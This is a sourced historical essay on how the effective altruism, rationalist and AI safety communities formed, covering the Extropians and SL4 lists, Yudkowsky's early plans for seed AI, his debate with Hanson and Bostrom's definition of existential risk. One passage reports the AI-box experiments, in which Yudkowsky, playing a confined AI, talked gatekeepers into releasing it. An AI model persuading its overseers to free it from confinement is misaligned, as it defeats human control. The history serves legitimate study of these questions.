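# How the effective altruism and AI safety communities began, as told by early participants, journalists and scholars

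## What were these movements, and who has written their history?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others most, and then act on the findings. AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, which in this history mainly means AI more capable than people. Both took shape between the late 1990s and the late 2010s. They overlapped with the rationalist community, whose members gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to study and practise clearer thinking.

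Effective altruists trace much of their ethics to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In 1972 Singer argued that anyone who would ruin good clothes to save a drowning child should also give up luxuries to save children dying of poverty far away. The movement's first organisations asked the practical question this raises: which charities do the most good with a given sum? Members use the term "cause area" for a broad problem that donors or workers choose to address, such as global poverty, animal welfare or existential risk. Many early members favoured earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Some later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

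Concern about AI began separately, among transhumanists, who think people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. The Extropians, a transhumanist group active from the late 1980s, ran a mailing list that brought together many people who later figured in this history. They discussed superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Some of them came to see it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI with no formal education after high school, used the term Friendly AI for a superintelligent AI designed to stay beneficial to people. In 2000 Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future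 of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became a large funder of both movements. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the donors Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* summarises a 2014 survey of effective altruists that gives some early figures on the overlap. Of the 813 people who counted themselves as members, 71% supported global poverty as a cause and 54% supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (existential risk); they could name several causes. MIRI came fourth among their charities, behind three that GiveWell recommended. In 2013, the first EA Summit had brought staff from GiveWell and the Oxford groups together for seven days with staff from MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality,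 a rationalist training organisation.

Observers differ on how closely the two movements are related. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, a short guide from October 2026, describes them as overlapping heavily in membership and ideas. Noahpinion's *Four eras of San Francisco tech culture* calls EA a largely separate movement that appeals to some rationalists and shares some of their social circles. The 2014 survey cannot settle the question because it covered only people who already called themselves effective altruists. It left out rationalists who didn't use that label and AI researchers who came to safety work from university departments.

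### The main foundings, 2000 to 2017

All the dates below except the Felicifia forum's come from Issa Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism*, its companion *Timeline of AI safety*, and the EA Forum entry. The Felicifia date comes from a participant's recollection, Anthis's *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (2022).

| Date | Founding | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | Singularity Institute | AI risk organisation, later MIRI |
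| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Bostrom's research institute at Oxford |
| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias | Blog of the economist Robin Hanson, with Yudkowsky as a main writer |
| 2007 | GiveWell | Charity evaluator set up by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld |
| 2008 | Felicifia forum | Online forum for utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce |
| February 2009 | LessWrong | Group blog that Yudkowsky started from his Overcoming Bias posts |
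| November 2009 | Giving What We Can | Oxford society whose members pledge a share of their income |
| 2010 | DeepMind | London AI company |
| February 2011 | 80,000 Hours | Careers advice for people who want to do good |
| 2011 | GiveWell Labs | GiveWell project that became Open Philanthropy |
| December 2011 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Umbrella charity for the two Oxford groups |
| March 2014 | Future of Life Institute | Non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies |
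| September 2014 | Effective Altruism Forum | The movement's main discussion site |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | AI laboratory, at first a non-profit |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley |
| April 2017 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Support organisation for researchers on existential risk |

Even simple dates in these histories need checking. Rice's timeline attributes the "soft launch" of February 2011 to Giving What We Can, but the source it cites attributes it to 80,000 Hours. According to the EA Forum entry, the rationalists gathered around Overcoming Bias "from the early 2000s", but the blog did not exist until some years later. Three accounts date the partnership between GiveWell and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, to 2011, June 2012 and 2014. These dates may refer to the first dealings, the public announcement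 and the adoption of the new name, respectively.

### What the evidence consists of

Messages and posts written at the time are less affected by hindsight than accounts written from memory ten years later. Jeff Kaufman (2012), in *A Name for a Movement?*, listed eight names then in use for the new kind of giving and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". Kaufman later added dated notes but left the original text unchanged, so readers can still see how unsettled the name seemed in March 2012.

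The Extropians' email list opened in 1991, but its subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions private, and the collection that Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute put online in 2012 began with 1998. A reader who copied the archive also found messages from 1996 and 1997 in it, and asked why anyone thought they were private. The site that had held them until then blocked search engines, so none of the posts appeared in Google. Bostrom joined the list in 1995 and Yudkowsky posted often as a teenager in the mid-1990s, so the public record is thinnest for the years when they first encountered these ideas.

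The Felicifia forum went offline in 2018, and a former user has kept a copy online since 2020, as Anthis records. Much of the email and social media from the same years is lost. The surviving record over-represents people who wrote at length in public. Conversations in Oxford common rooms and Californian group houses left little trace, and so did most talks between organisations and their donors.

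A large archive also lets a hostile reader find almost any connection. In September 2026, DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* announced a map of the EA network. Such a map can show that two people sat on the same board or took money from the same fund, but the documents seldom show whether one of them changed the other's mind.

Recollections fill part of the gap, since participants can explain motives and private talks that no forum preserved. The most useful ones draw on documents. In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014), William MacAskill, a co-founder of the Oxford groups, quoted old emails and warned that his list of voters might be incomplete. The emails were good evidence about his own circle but poor evidence about anyone else, and readers soon found uses of the phrase outside Oxford from 2003 and 2007.

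Authors also tend to date the movement's beginning to when they themselves arrived. The published version of a 2016 talk by Ord and MacAskill dates the community's beginning to 2009, the year they launched Giving What We Can. Anthis, who found Felicifia soon after it opened in 2008, prefers the period from 2008 to 2012, and says the movement came from four overlapping groups: the Singularity Institute with LessWrong, GiveWell with Good Ventures, Felicifia, and the Oxford organisations. Another early Felicifia member accepted the list but objected that Anthis's essay could make the forum look as important as Oxford. Anthis replied that Felicifia got more space because Anthis had seen that part first-hand. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, an October 2026 column defending the movement, Singer calls Giving What We Can the first EA organisation, which is true only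 if one excludes GiveWell, founded two years earlier.

Loyalty of this kind is easy to allow for, because writers usually declare it. Grievance is harder to allow for, because someone who left after a quarrel may remember real faults that loyal members have forgotten, but may also remember earlier years as if the quarrel had already begun.

Organisations also leave tax forms, annual reports and grant pages. These are dated, and their wording often had consequences, so they are good evidence of what an organisation said it was doing in a given year. The *Timeline of AI safety* quotes the purpose that the Singularity Institute (SIAI) gave on its tax form from 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Later descriptions of the institute as a body that warns against AI tend to obscure this plan to build one. The timeline also quotes the institute's report for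 2009, which called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". An admission like that is better evidence than a later denial or accusation.

But donors also read these reports. *Building sustainable momentum*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's report on 2025, reports that the number of people engaging with the centre's programmes grew by 20–25%, against targets of 7.5–10%. It mentions the declines of the previous two years, which made growth easier to achieve, but the centre chose the measure, the targets and the starting point.

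### Muehlhauser's history of 2012

An early attempt at a full history mixed all these kinds of evidence. In March 2012 Muehlhauser, who had become executive director of the Singularity Institute the year before, posted an account on LessWrong of how people came to worry about AI. It began with the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, moved on to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, and then focused on three living men: Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom. Muehlhauser admitted to skipping many people and events, asked readers for additions, and apologised for giving his colleague Yudkowsky more space than the other two.

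Muehlhauser described Yudkowsky's long 2001 essay, *Creating Friendly AI*, as brilliant but also disorganised and opaque. He listed more than thirty earlier works that it could have cited, whereas Yudkowsky had still maintained in 2006 that there were no major works to cite.

Readers complained all the same, mostly about tone. The section on Yudkowsky opened with a childhood test score in the 99.9998th percentile, which came from Yudkowsky's own autobiographical essay. One reader laughed out loud and could not tell whether it was a joke. The same reader warned that such passages were exactly why outsiders accused the community of worshipping Yudkowsky, and another compared the whole piece to a high school history textbook. (A third reported, with a smiley, that seeing the facts set out plainly had cut their hero worship by 20 to 40 per cent.)

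Other objections concerned the content. Muehlhauser had written that a mailing list connected to the institute hosted some of "the most advanced work in decision theory anywhere in the world" (decision theory is the study of rational choice). A reader called this false in many senses, and the post now has "interesting" in place of "advanced". Another reader wanted the post to describe Vernor Vinge, whose essay and novels had spread the idea of runaway machine intelligence, as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist. The correction was accurate, but the reader justified it more as advocacy than as history, arguing that people dismiss AI risk as science fiction and that mentioning Vinge's title would help.

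In a follow-up post, Muehlhauser dated the main ideas up to 1993 and concluded that they had developed over decades as they passed between many people. When a reader doubted that this was worth the time, Muehlhauser replied that showing how many people had contributed might reduce unwarranted hero worship. The timeline stops just as the Extropians' list becomes important.

The two posts are still useful, especially for the early sources they collect. Other histories also reuse material from them, which readers may not notice. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes a 1977 novel about a computer worm in Muehlhauser's words, and the EA Forum entry lists the same sixteen Felicifia users as Anthis. Two histories of these movements may therefore agree because they are repeating the same source.

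### Accounts from outside

Reporters can question people who no longer speak to each other and print what an organisation would leave out. But they depend on access, and a profile tends to take its scenes and its view of who mattered from the person who granted the interviews. The picture of the movement that readers get also depends on when an article appeared. The EA Forum entry mentions a favourable New Yorker profile of MacAskill from August 2022 and a February 2023 Time investigation of alleged sexual harassment and abuse in the community. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed between the two, in November 2022.

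Academic studies take longer to produce and appear later. The best of them explain how the researchers chose their documents and interviewees, which hardly any memoir or magazine article does. But they draw on the same incomplete archives, and academics are not necessarily detached from the movements, since Singer, MacAskill and Bostrom are all academics themselves. Publication counts can also mislead. Rice's timeline lists the number of Google Scholar results for "effective altruism" as 960 for 1980, 4,800 for 2000 and 17,600 by 2017. The first two figures are from long before the movement had its name, so the search must have picked up many papers that merely contained both words, and the increase is weak evidence of the movement's growth.

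Who started these movements has been a political question since September 2026. After leaders of AI companies called for slower development, allies of President Trump blamed effective altruism. In *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) describe a memo they obtained, which claims that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and lists Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, among its builders. They say its author is a Trump adviser who does not work at the White House, although AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls it a White House memo. Noahpinion objects that effective altruists are the wrong group to blame, since the rationalists had the basic ideas before effective altruists joined in. AFP found the movement's organisers keen to explain themselves. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can,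 thought it was good that the movement has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

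## How did a futurist mailing list become a community worried about AI?

About 2,000 people sent 130,000 messages to the Extropians' email list over some eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. They discussed subjects from Mars and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to politics and AI. Besides Bostrom and Hanson, the members included the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the cryptographer Hal Finney. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who later became research director of the Singularity Institute, described the group in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) as computer geeks who wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way.

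Yudkowsky shared the enthusiasm. In November 1996, aged 17, he wrote an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". He used "the Singularity" to mean the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, and he wanted it soon. In September 1998 members of the list argued about the idea with Vinge. Hanson selected 15 posts from that argument, including four of his own and two of Yudkowsky's (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). So Hanson and Yudkowsky were discussing the subject ten years before their better-known debate of 2008.

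### From the Extropians to SL4

Some Extropians complained that the list produced a lot of talk, much of it poor, and no action. In February 1999 Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, proposed software to filter out off-topic and crankish posts. In *Re: Improving the list*, Yudkowsky (1999) liked the idea but wanted to try a simpler veto first. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000.

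That April Yudkowsky announced a separate list for "Singularitarians". Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *LIST: Singularitarians* that its members wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He approved every subscriber himself. Ordinary enthusiasts had to show that they were intelligent, polite and practical, but he expected to relax the rules for "any random millionaire" who was interested, because the movement was shorter of money than of intelligence. He barred members from discussing whether a future was desirable in principle, and let them bring up ethics only briefly, for instance to oppose a specific proposal. Anyone who wanted more philosophy could find it on the Extropians list.

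Yudkowsky wrote on 5 April that the list would open on 11 April, but the charter pasted below his email gave the launch date as Sunday 11 March. The March date must be a slip, because 11 March was a Thursday and 11 April was a Sunday. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a companion to Rice's other timelines, repeats the error.

Yudkowsky's next list, SL4, carried its first message on 6 February 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", from a scale on which Yudkowsky had ranked ideas about the future by how strange people found them. Level 0 was the technology of everyday life, and level 1 included virtual reality and living to a hundred. A typical science-fiction fan was at level 2, comfortable with medical immortality and major genetic engineering. Level 3 included nanotechnology and AI equal to a human being, and level 4 included superintelligence and the Singularity.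 Yudkowsky thought that people could absorb ideas one level above their own, but that anything much higher would frighten them or seem mad.

Readers soon began to use the scale to describe what fascinated people. In a message to the Extropians in October 2000, Yudkowsky protested that a person's level was supposed to measure what no longer shocked them. Someone at level 2 could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair", and he put New Agers at about minus 3 because pyramids could still impress them. But since almost everyone was using the levels the other way, he supposed he would have to revise the definition to match.

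Gordon Worley, who was on the Extropians list in the late 1990s and followed Yudkowsky to SL4, believes that the community began there. He remembers many wild ideas, but above all a long argument about whether AI with abilities as general as a person's would be safe by default or dangerous. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous and eventually convinced Worley, though some of the others never agreed. Yudkowsky had not held this view from the beginning, as what he published in 2000 shows, but Worley gives few dates, and a reader could easily suppose that he had.

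### A plan to build superintelligence by 2010

On January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he had published a plan to reach the Singularity. His email gave a target date of 2010, assuming work started soon. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that 2005 would be better.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. He thought it was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, through a war fought with nanotechnological weapons. He wanted superintelligence to arrive first and prevent such a war, so he saw delay as dangerous.

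Volunteers would first write a programming language called Flare, then build Aicore, an open-source AI architecture that could find bugs and make software cheaper to write. Businesses would adopt it, and an industry would grow around it, with programmers improving the AI for their own profit. With that support, a central team would build a "seed AI" named Elisson. A seed AI starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use that intelligence to redesign itself again. Once Elisson looked promising enough, the team would quietly rent a supercomputer to run Elisson on.

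Yudkowsky expected an AI that came close to human intelligence to pass it quickly, because its skill as a programmer would be growing while it reprogrammed itself. Using a small laboratory, it could probably develop nanotechnology in a couple of days. Tiny machines would then spread across the world in secret until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. (He admitted that he was no expert on nanotechnology and could be completely wrong about this part.)

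Much of the plan concerned money and public opinion. A non-profit institute would employ the first programmers, and he hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would pay for it. If governments tried to regulate AI, he thought supporters should resist or evade the rules, and the project might have to move to Australia or China. The longest chapter covered what to do if nanotechnology came first. The table of contents lists no chapter on giving the AI good motives.

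Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the institute on 27 July 2000. Five weeks later he marked large parts of the plan as obsolete. In a note, he explained that the institute did not intend to work in the open and might not need an AI industry at all. On paper, the new plan was more secretive and more ambitious, with a private team building the seed AI in three stages. The changes came mainly from a better understanding of how to design a seed AI, which might make the job cheaper than he had thought. He did not mention any new worry about what the AI would do.

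### The change of mind, as Yudkowsky told it in 2008

In September 2008, Yudkowsky published a series of autobiographical posts describing how he had changed his mind. He posted daily at the end of that month, according to the index on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. He treated his earlier selves almost as separate characters, calling them Eliezer1997, Eliezer2000 and so on.

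The story begins with an argument that building superintelligence must be right. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, which the website Read the Sequences reprints, sets it out. Suppose that life has meaning with probability p, and that in that case an action a produces an outcome worth U(a). If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth 0. The expected value of the action is then

p × U(a) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × U(a)

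The second term is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action is best. One should therefore act as if life has meaning. People have argued for thousands of years about what the meaning is, so the problem is probably too hard for them to solve without a superintelligence. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence might kill everyone must be claiming either that this would be the right thing to do or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine cannot be wrong.

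By 2008 Yudkowsky saw a great many faults in this argument. The arithmetic works just as well if every outcome is worth 100, so it shows only that a case in which all outcomes are equally good makes no difference to a decision. More seriously, he had assumed without noticing that a reason able to compel any mind would be the same thing that people mean by "right".

Yudkowsky's first doubt, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, came in 2000 and seemed minor. Some people might prefer not to die even if life was meaningless, which would give them a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute out of altruism, would probably prefer to stay alive, and Yudkowsky did not want to mislead him. So he began to work out a fallback morality, in case a superintelligence did not discover one for itself. He still believed his theory,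 but for the first time he had to think about how a programmer would put a morality into a machine.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Eliezer Yudkowsky placed the real break in his thinking after 2002 and credited it to a science-fiction story he never finished. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which designed the human brain without foresight. The story's plot needed a third thing, a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen. With three examples, he could see that each squeezed the future into a narrow region of what was possible, and he called anything that did so an "optimization process".

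This view of intelligence removed the assurance that a smarter AI would be moral. In it, an AI has a model that connects actions with outcomes and a utility function that scores the outcomes, and it steers towards the highest score. A programmer could put in any function, and greater intelligence would make the AI better at reaching its goal without making the goal better. Yudkowsky looked again at his 1997 design and saw a problem he had missed for six years. So far as the design made sense, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and killed everyone in the process.

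Eliezer Yudkowsky had to change his plans. Readers of his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted the passage where he realized he had to stop and say "I'm not ready". He wrote that he now understood that a person could do everything they were supposed to do and Nature could still kill them.

### Where the documents differ from the retelling

The documents confirm the outline of this story. *The Plan to Singularity* shows the hurry and the fear of nanotechnology that Yudkowsky described eight years later. He warned that the rest of his account might be unreliable, because he could not stand to read his old writing, people who were there had already corrected him once, and he was unsure what order the events had happened in, "let alone what year". Names like Eliezer2001 therefore suggest more precise dates than he claimed to know. An index of the posts, LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's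 Coming of Age*, dates the last step to 2003.

The 2008 posts also differ from the plan in emphasis. In the posts, the great mistake is a philosophical one about the nature of morality. In the plan, Yudkowsky told readers he assumed they already knew why a Singularity was desirable, then discussed programming languages, fundraising and deadlines. Someone who read only the plan would conclude that he was mainly trying to win a race. He may well have held the philosophical argument as strongly as he remembered, but he did not use it to recruit people.

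The larger discrepancy concerns June 2001, when the institute published his long essay *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In the abstract, he treats whether an AI would be helpful or hostile as an open question and promises to describe the design features needed to make one benevolent. A reader at the time would have thought he took the danger seriously and had a solution. In 2008 he called this a "rearguard action against the truth". By that account, Friendly AI was then only a precaution, and he did not yet think he knew that a superintelligence could go badly wrong. If his memory is right, he was writing publicly about safety a year or two before he fully believed in the danger. He also had a design in 2001, but by about 2003 had concluded that he did not know how to make one.

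The institute took much longer to give up the idea of building an AI. It is unclear exactly when the shift happened, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a chapter on the history of the field. Tax forms and staff lists offer some evidence. From 2007 the institute's stated purpose was to develop a "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and to build a research community around it. Goertzel became its director of research that year, and in 2008 an institute grant helped to start OpenCog, his open-source attempt at a general AI. At the time, Yudkowsky, who had founded the institute, was explaining to his readers why nobody was ready to build one. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after the institute had lost interest in OpenCog.

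Two AI researchers argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on the post about his folly. Goertzel wrote that thinking about AI because one did not yet know enough to build it already had a common name, theoretical AI research. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected to the strategy. He expected that anyone who tried to make AI friendly without a concrete design would miss important things. He also thought the work would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the cautious team would finish second and have no influence on the future. Yudkowsky answered that good behaviour was not a separate module that someone could add to a finished machine. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, saw no point in building powerful AI first unless the result was going to be good. Neither Legg nor Yudkowsky gave way on whether caution was any use to a team that finished second.

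A reader named Cormac asked how much these large mistakes had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current thinking. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* returned to the question in 2022, using his record to assess how far others should trust his estimates of the danger. After a long discussion, its author decided that a second version should either drop the overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly. The history can support either side, since Yudkowsky was sure of a false and dangerous idea for years but also worked his way out of it and published the whole embarrassing story.

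### Why people worried about AI began to teach rationality

SL4 held its first online chat on 9 February 2002, on a server lent by the Extropians, according to Yudkowsky's announcement. The chat room later had its own home. According to the SL4 website, a dozen or more people were always there, but there was no guarantee that whoever answered a newcomer's questions would know what the Singularity was.

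A month after that first chat, Yudkowsky tested some people's belief that a superintelligence would be safe if it were sealed in a computer and could only talk. He played the AI in a typed conversation, and Nathan Russell played a gatekeeper who had only to refuse to let it out. Russell let it out, as did David McFadzean that July and Carl Shulman in 2005. Neither side published the conversations, and three volunteers are a small sample, but the community had been debating the question in the abstract and took the results seriously.

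Worley remembers the chat room as fun and a huge waste of time. Worley writes that the members also turned out to be "all too stupid to help" with Friendly AI, even though many of them now thought AI would be dangerous. They had enough raw intelligence but reasoned badly, and could not tell why. Worley once failed to follow some simple reasoning about probability, which frustrated Yudkowsky so much that he wrote a guide to the subject.

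"An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning", from 2003, taught Bayes' theorem, a rule for how far to change your mind when you get new evidence. It opened with a medical example in which 1% of women at a routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, about 950 also test positive. So among the roughly 1,030 women with a positive result, only 80 have cancer, or 7.8%, which is far lower than most people guess, including doctors.

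Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for teaching people to think. In April 2003 he told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on the theory and practice of rationality. This message is better evidence than Worley's memory because Yudkowsky wrote it at the time and was explaining his own purpose. But the two accounts are compatible. If the people on hand did not reason well enough to help, a book could both train them and attract others.

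In 2008 Yudkowsky added a more personal motive. His own errors had convinced him that a clever person who is good at winning arguments can defend a false belief for years. He had been quick to find flaws in objections to his theory but had never searched the theory itself as hard. He described the blog posts he was writing as "the letter I wish I could have written to myself". One commenter suggested that the blog was really a project for improving human intelligence, since Yudkowsky had once wanted someone to pay for that. Another remembered making a similar suggestion six weeks earlier, which Yudkowsky had denied.

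Worley recalls a lull after Yudkowsky left the chat room, until Hanson's new blog, Overcoming Bias, brought people back. The summary in the later version of the institute's timeline credits Yudkowsky with founding the blog, but the entry for November 2006 correctly names Hanson. Yudkowsky's long series of essays there, known as the Sequences, covered probability, psychology, evolution and quantum physics as well as AI. He finished them in April 2009, two months after starting LessWrong, where members could publish their own posts.

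LessWrong changed who joined the community. People who came to SL4 were already interested in superintelligence, but a reader might come to LessWrong for the psychology and encounter the argument about AI months later. In its report for 2009, the institute said the site was valuable for recruitment and introduced people to the kind of thinking they needed for "optimal philanthropy". In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel in which Harry reasons like a scientist. Several of the institute's larger donors first heard of the institute through the novel.

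### The debate with Hanson

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in a long exchange of posts on Overcoming Bias about how suddenly AI would improve itself. Both expected machines to match human intelligence eventually and to speed up economic growth enormously, but they disagreed about whether a single AI could become much more powerful than the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky thought this was likely, and that it would take weeks or hours rather than years. He argued that people had so far invented better tools, including tools for making tools, without much changing the brain that did the inventing, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that did the rewriting. He also pointed to evolution. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains in size and design, yet humans went to the Moon, so a moderate improvement in a mind can apparently make an enormous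 difference to what it can do.

He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. The idea can be put in simple terms. Suppose that each improvement makes possible a further improvement k times as large. The total gain from a first improvement of size 1 is then

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is less than 1, this adds up to 1 / (1 − k), which is 2 when k is one half, and progress dies away. If k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. A small change in an AI's design could therefore take it from slow progress to an explosion with little warning.

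Hanson, an economist, started from the history of growth. In *Fund UberTool?* he imagined a venture capitalist receiving a business plan from a company called UberTool, which claims to have found a set of tools that improve one another and proposes to develop them privately until it can outdo everyone else. Hanson pointed out that tools have always helped to improve other tools. He argued that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. An investor should therefore doubt that UberTool had found the next one.

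Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had hoped in the 1960s that computers would help his team design better computers. The team produced remarkable inventions but did not take over the world. Hanson also thought that most of what makes a mind capable is a vast amount of detailed knowledge, which no single clever design can replace. He expected firms to buy, copy and share such knowledge, so their AIs would improve more or less together. He thought machines would probably first reach human ability through scans of human brains, which companies would run as software. Growth might then become extremely fast, but it would spread through the whole economy.

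Engelbart's example did not help either man's case much. Hanson thought it showed that self-improving tools do not lead to sudden dominance. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's brain had stayed the same throughout, so the tools had never improved the mind that was designing them. The disagreement was partly about what counts as evidence. Hanson trusted general patterns that economists had already tested on many past cases. Yudkowsky thought those patterns all came from a world in which the designers never changed, and would fail once they did. More economic history could not settle the dispute, and they had no measurement of k for a real AI.

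Yudkowsky later tried to make the question more precise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which identified the key issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional thinking power a mind gets by using what it has to improve itself. The institute published the original posts as a book in September 2013. The argument also mattered outside the blog. If Yudkowsky was right, the first team to build such an AI would settle the future for everyone, and a small group could do nothing more important than get the design right in advance. If Hanson was right, there would be many AIs and more time to correct mistakes, and the case for giving money to one small institute was much weaker.

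### Summits, a move to California and a new name

The institute spent its first years around Atlanta. It cancelled its Flare programming language in 2003, hired Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004 and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. A year later the investor Peter Thiel, by then a donor, joined its board of advisers.

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006. The Summits were held every year until 2012, in the Bay Area and New York, and gave people who knew one another from blogs a place to meet. They also reached a much wider audience than Friendly AI did. Speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity in 2045 and was far more optimistic about it than Yudkowsky. DeepMind's founders made a valuable contact through the 2010 Summit.

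Very few people were behind these events. In 2008 Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research project AI Impacts, tried to contact Yudkowsky to ask for a clearer account of why worrying about AI was a good plan. On a visit to the Bay Area soon afterwards, Grace met a handful of people who were worried about AI, one of whom argued strongly that it should come before climate change. Grace returned for a few months in 2009, still not very convinced, and argued with them a great deal. Grace recalls about twenty of them in the South Bay, the area around San Jose, and many more who commented on the blogs. The figure of twenty is an impression from many years later, and it leaves out Oxford and everyone who took part only online. Still, Grace lived among these people, and attendance at a Summit would be a poor guide to how many worked on the problem or arranged their lives around it.

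The institute's small size also made it vulnerable to theft. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that money was missing, and the institute reported a theft of $118,803 for the year. Its timeline attributes the theft to a contractor in one entry and to two former employees in another. The institute made Labenz its chief compliance officer in December.

Under Michael Vassar, its president from 2009, and then Muehlhauser, the institute gradually separated its activities. In May 2012 it announced that the group it had been calling "Rationality Org" would become the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The new centre taught reasoning techniques in workshops. Worley volunteered for a study of whether they worked, landed in the control group, and claims to have stayed in it ever since by never attending one. (People who had lived through the Berkeley scene of these years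 later made serious accusations about it.)

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Californian business that taught courses on new technology. One supporter, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale because the event had always been "off-topic" for the institute. Yudkowsky had also tired of the word "Singularity", which people by then associated with predictions about ever-faster computers that had little to do with his work. The institute announced its new name, MIRI, on 30 January 2013. Burden dates the change to 2012, perhaps because it came so soon after the sale. In April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would put less effort into outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

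The institute kept its original project as an option under its new name. From 2013 it gave its purpose as ensuring that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". It listed research, raising awareness and giving advice as ways to do this, and lastly, "as necessary", building such an intelligence itself, with humane and stable goals.

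## How did Nick Bostrom give the subject a home at Oxford?

Bostrom was on the same mailing list as Yudkowsky in the 1990s, but he pursued his interests through universities. He studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at Gothenburg, then took postgraduate degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, as the journalist Tom Ough reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter about Bostrom's institute. The chapter expands Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a 2024 article in the magazine Asterisk. Open Philanthropy, which became the institute's most important funder, also funds the magazine, as the article discloses.

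The article places Bostrom at Oxford by 2001, while the book places him there by 2003. The book is probably right, because the journal version of his *Existential Risks*, published in 2002, gives his address as Yale.

### Defining existential risk

That paper began as a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. Bostrom announced the written version in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, telling readers there was a substantial probability that humanity would fall victim to one of the risks the paper described.

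In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He called a harm endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or permanently ruins their chance of the kind of life they want, as a life sentence in prison would.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
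| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He meant risk in the subjective sense, based on what people know at the time. Some people feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure then.

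He divided the disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop into something beyond human. In a "shriek", a posthuman civilisation emerges but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation gradually loses nearly everything worth valuing.

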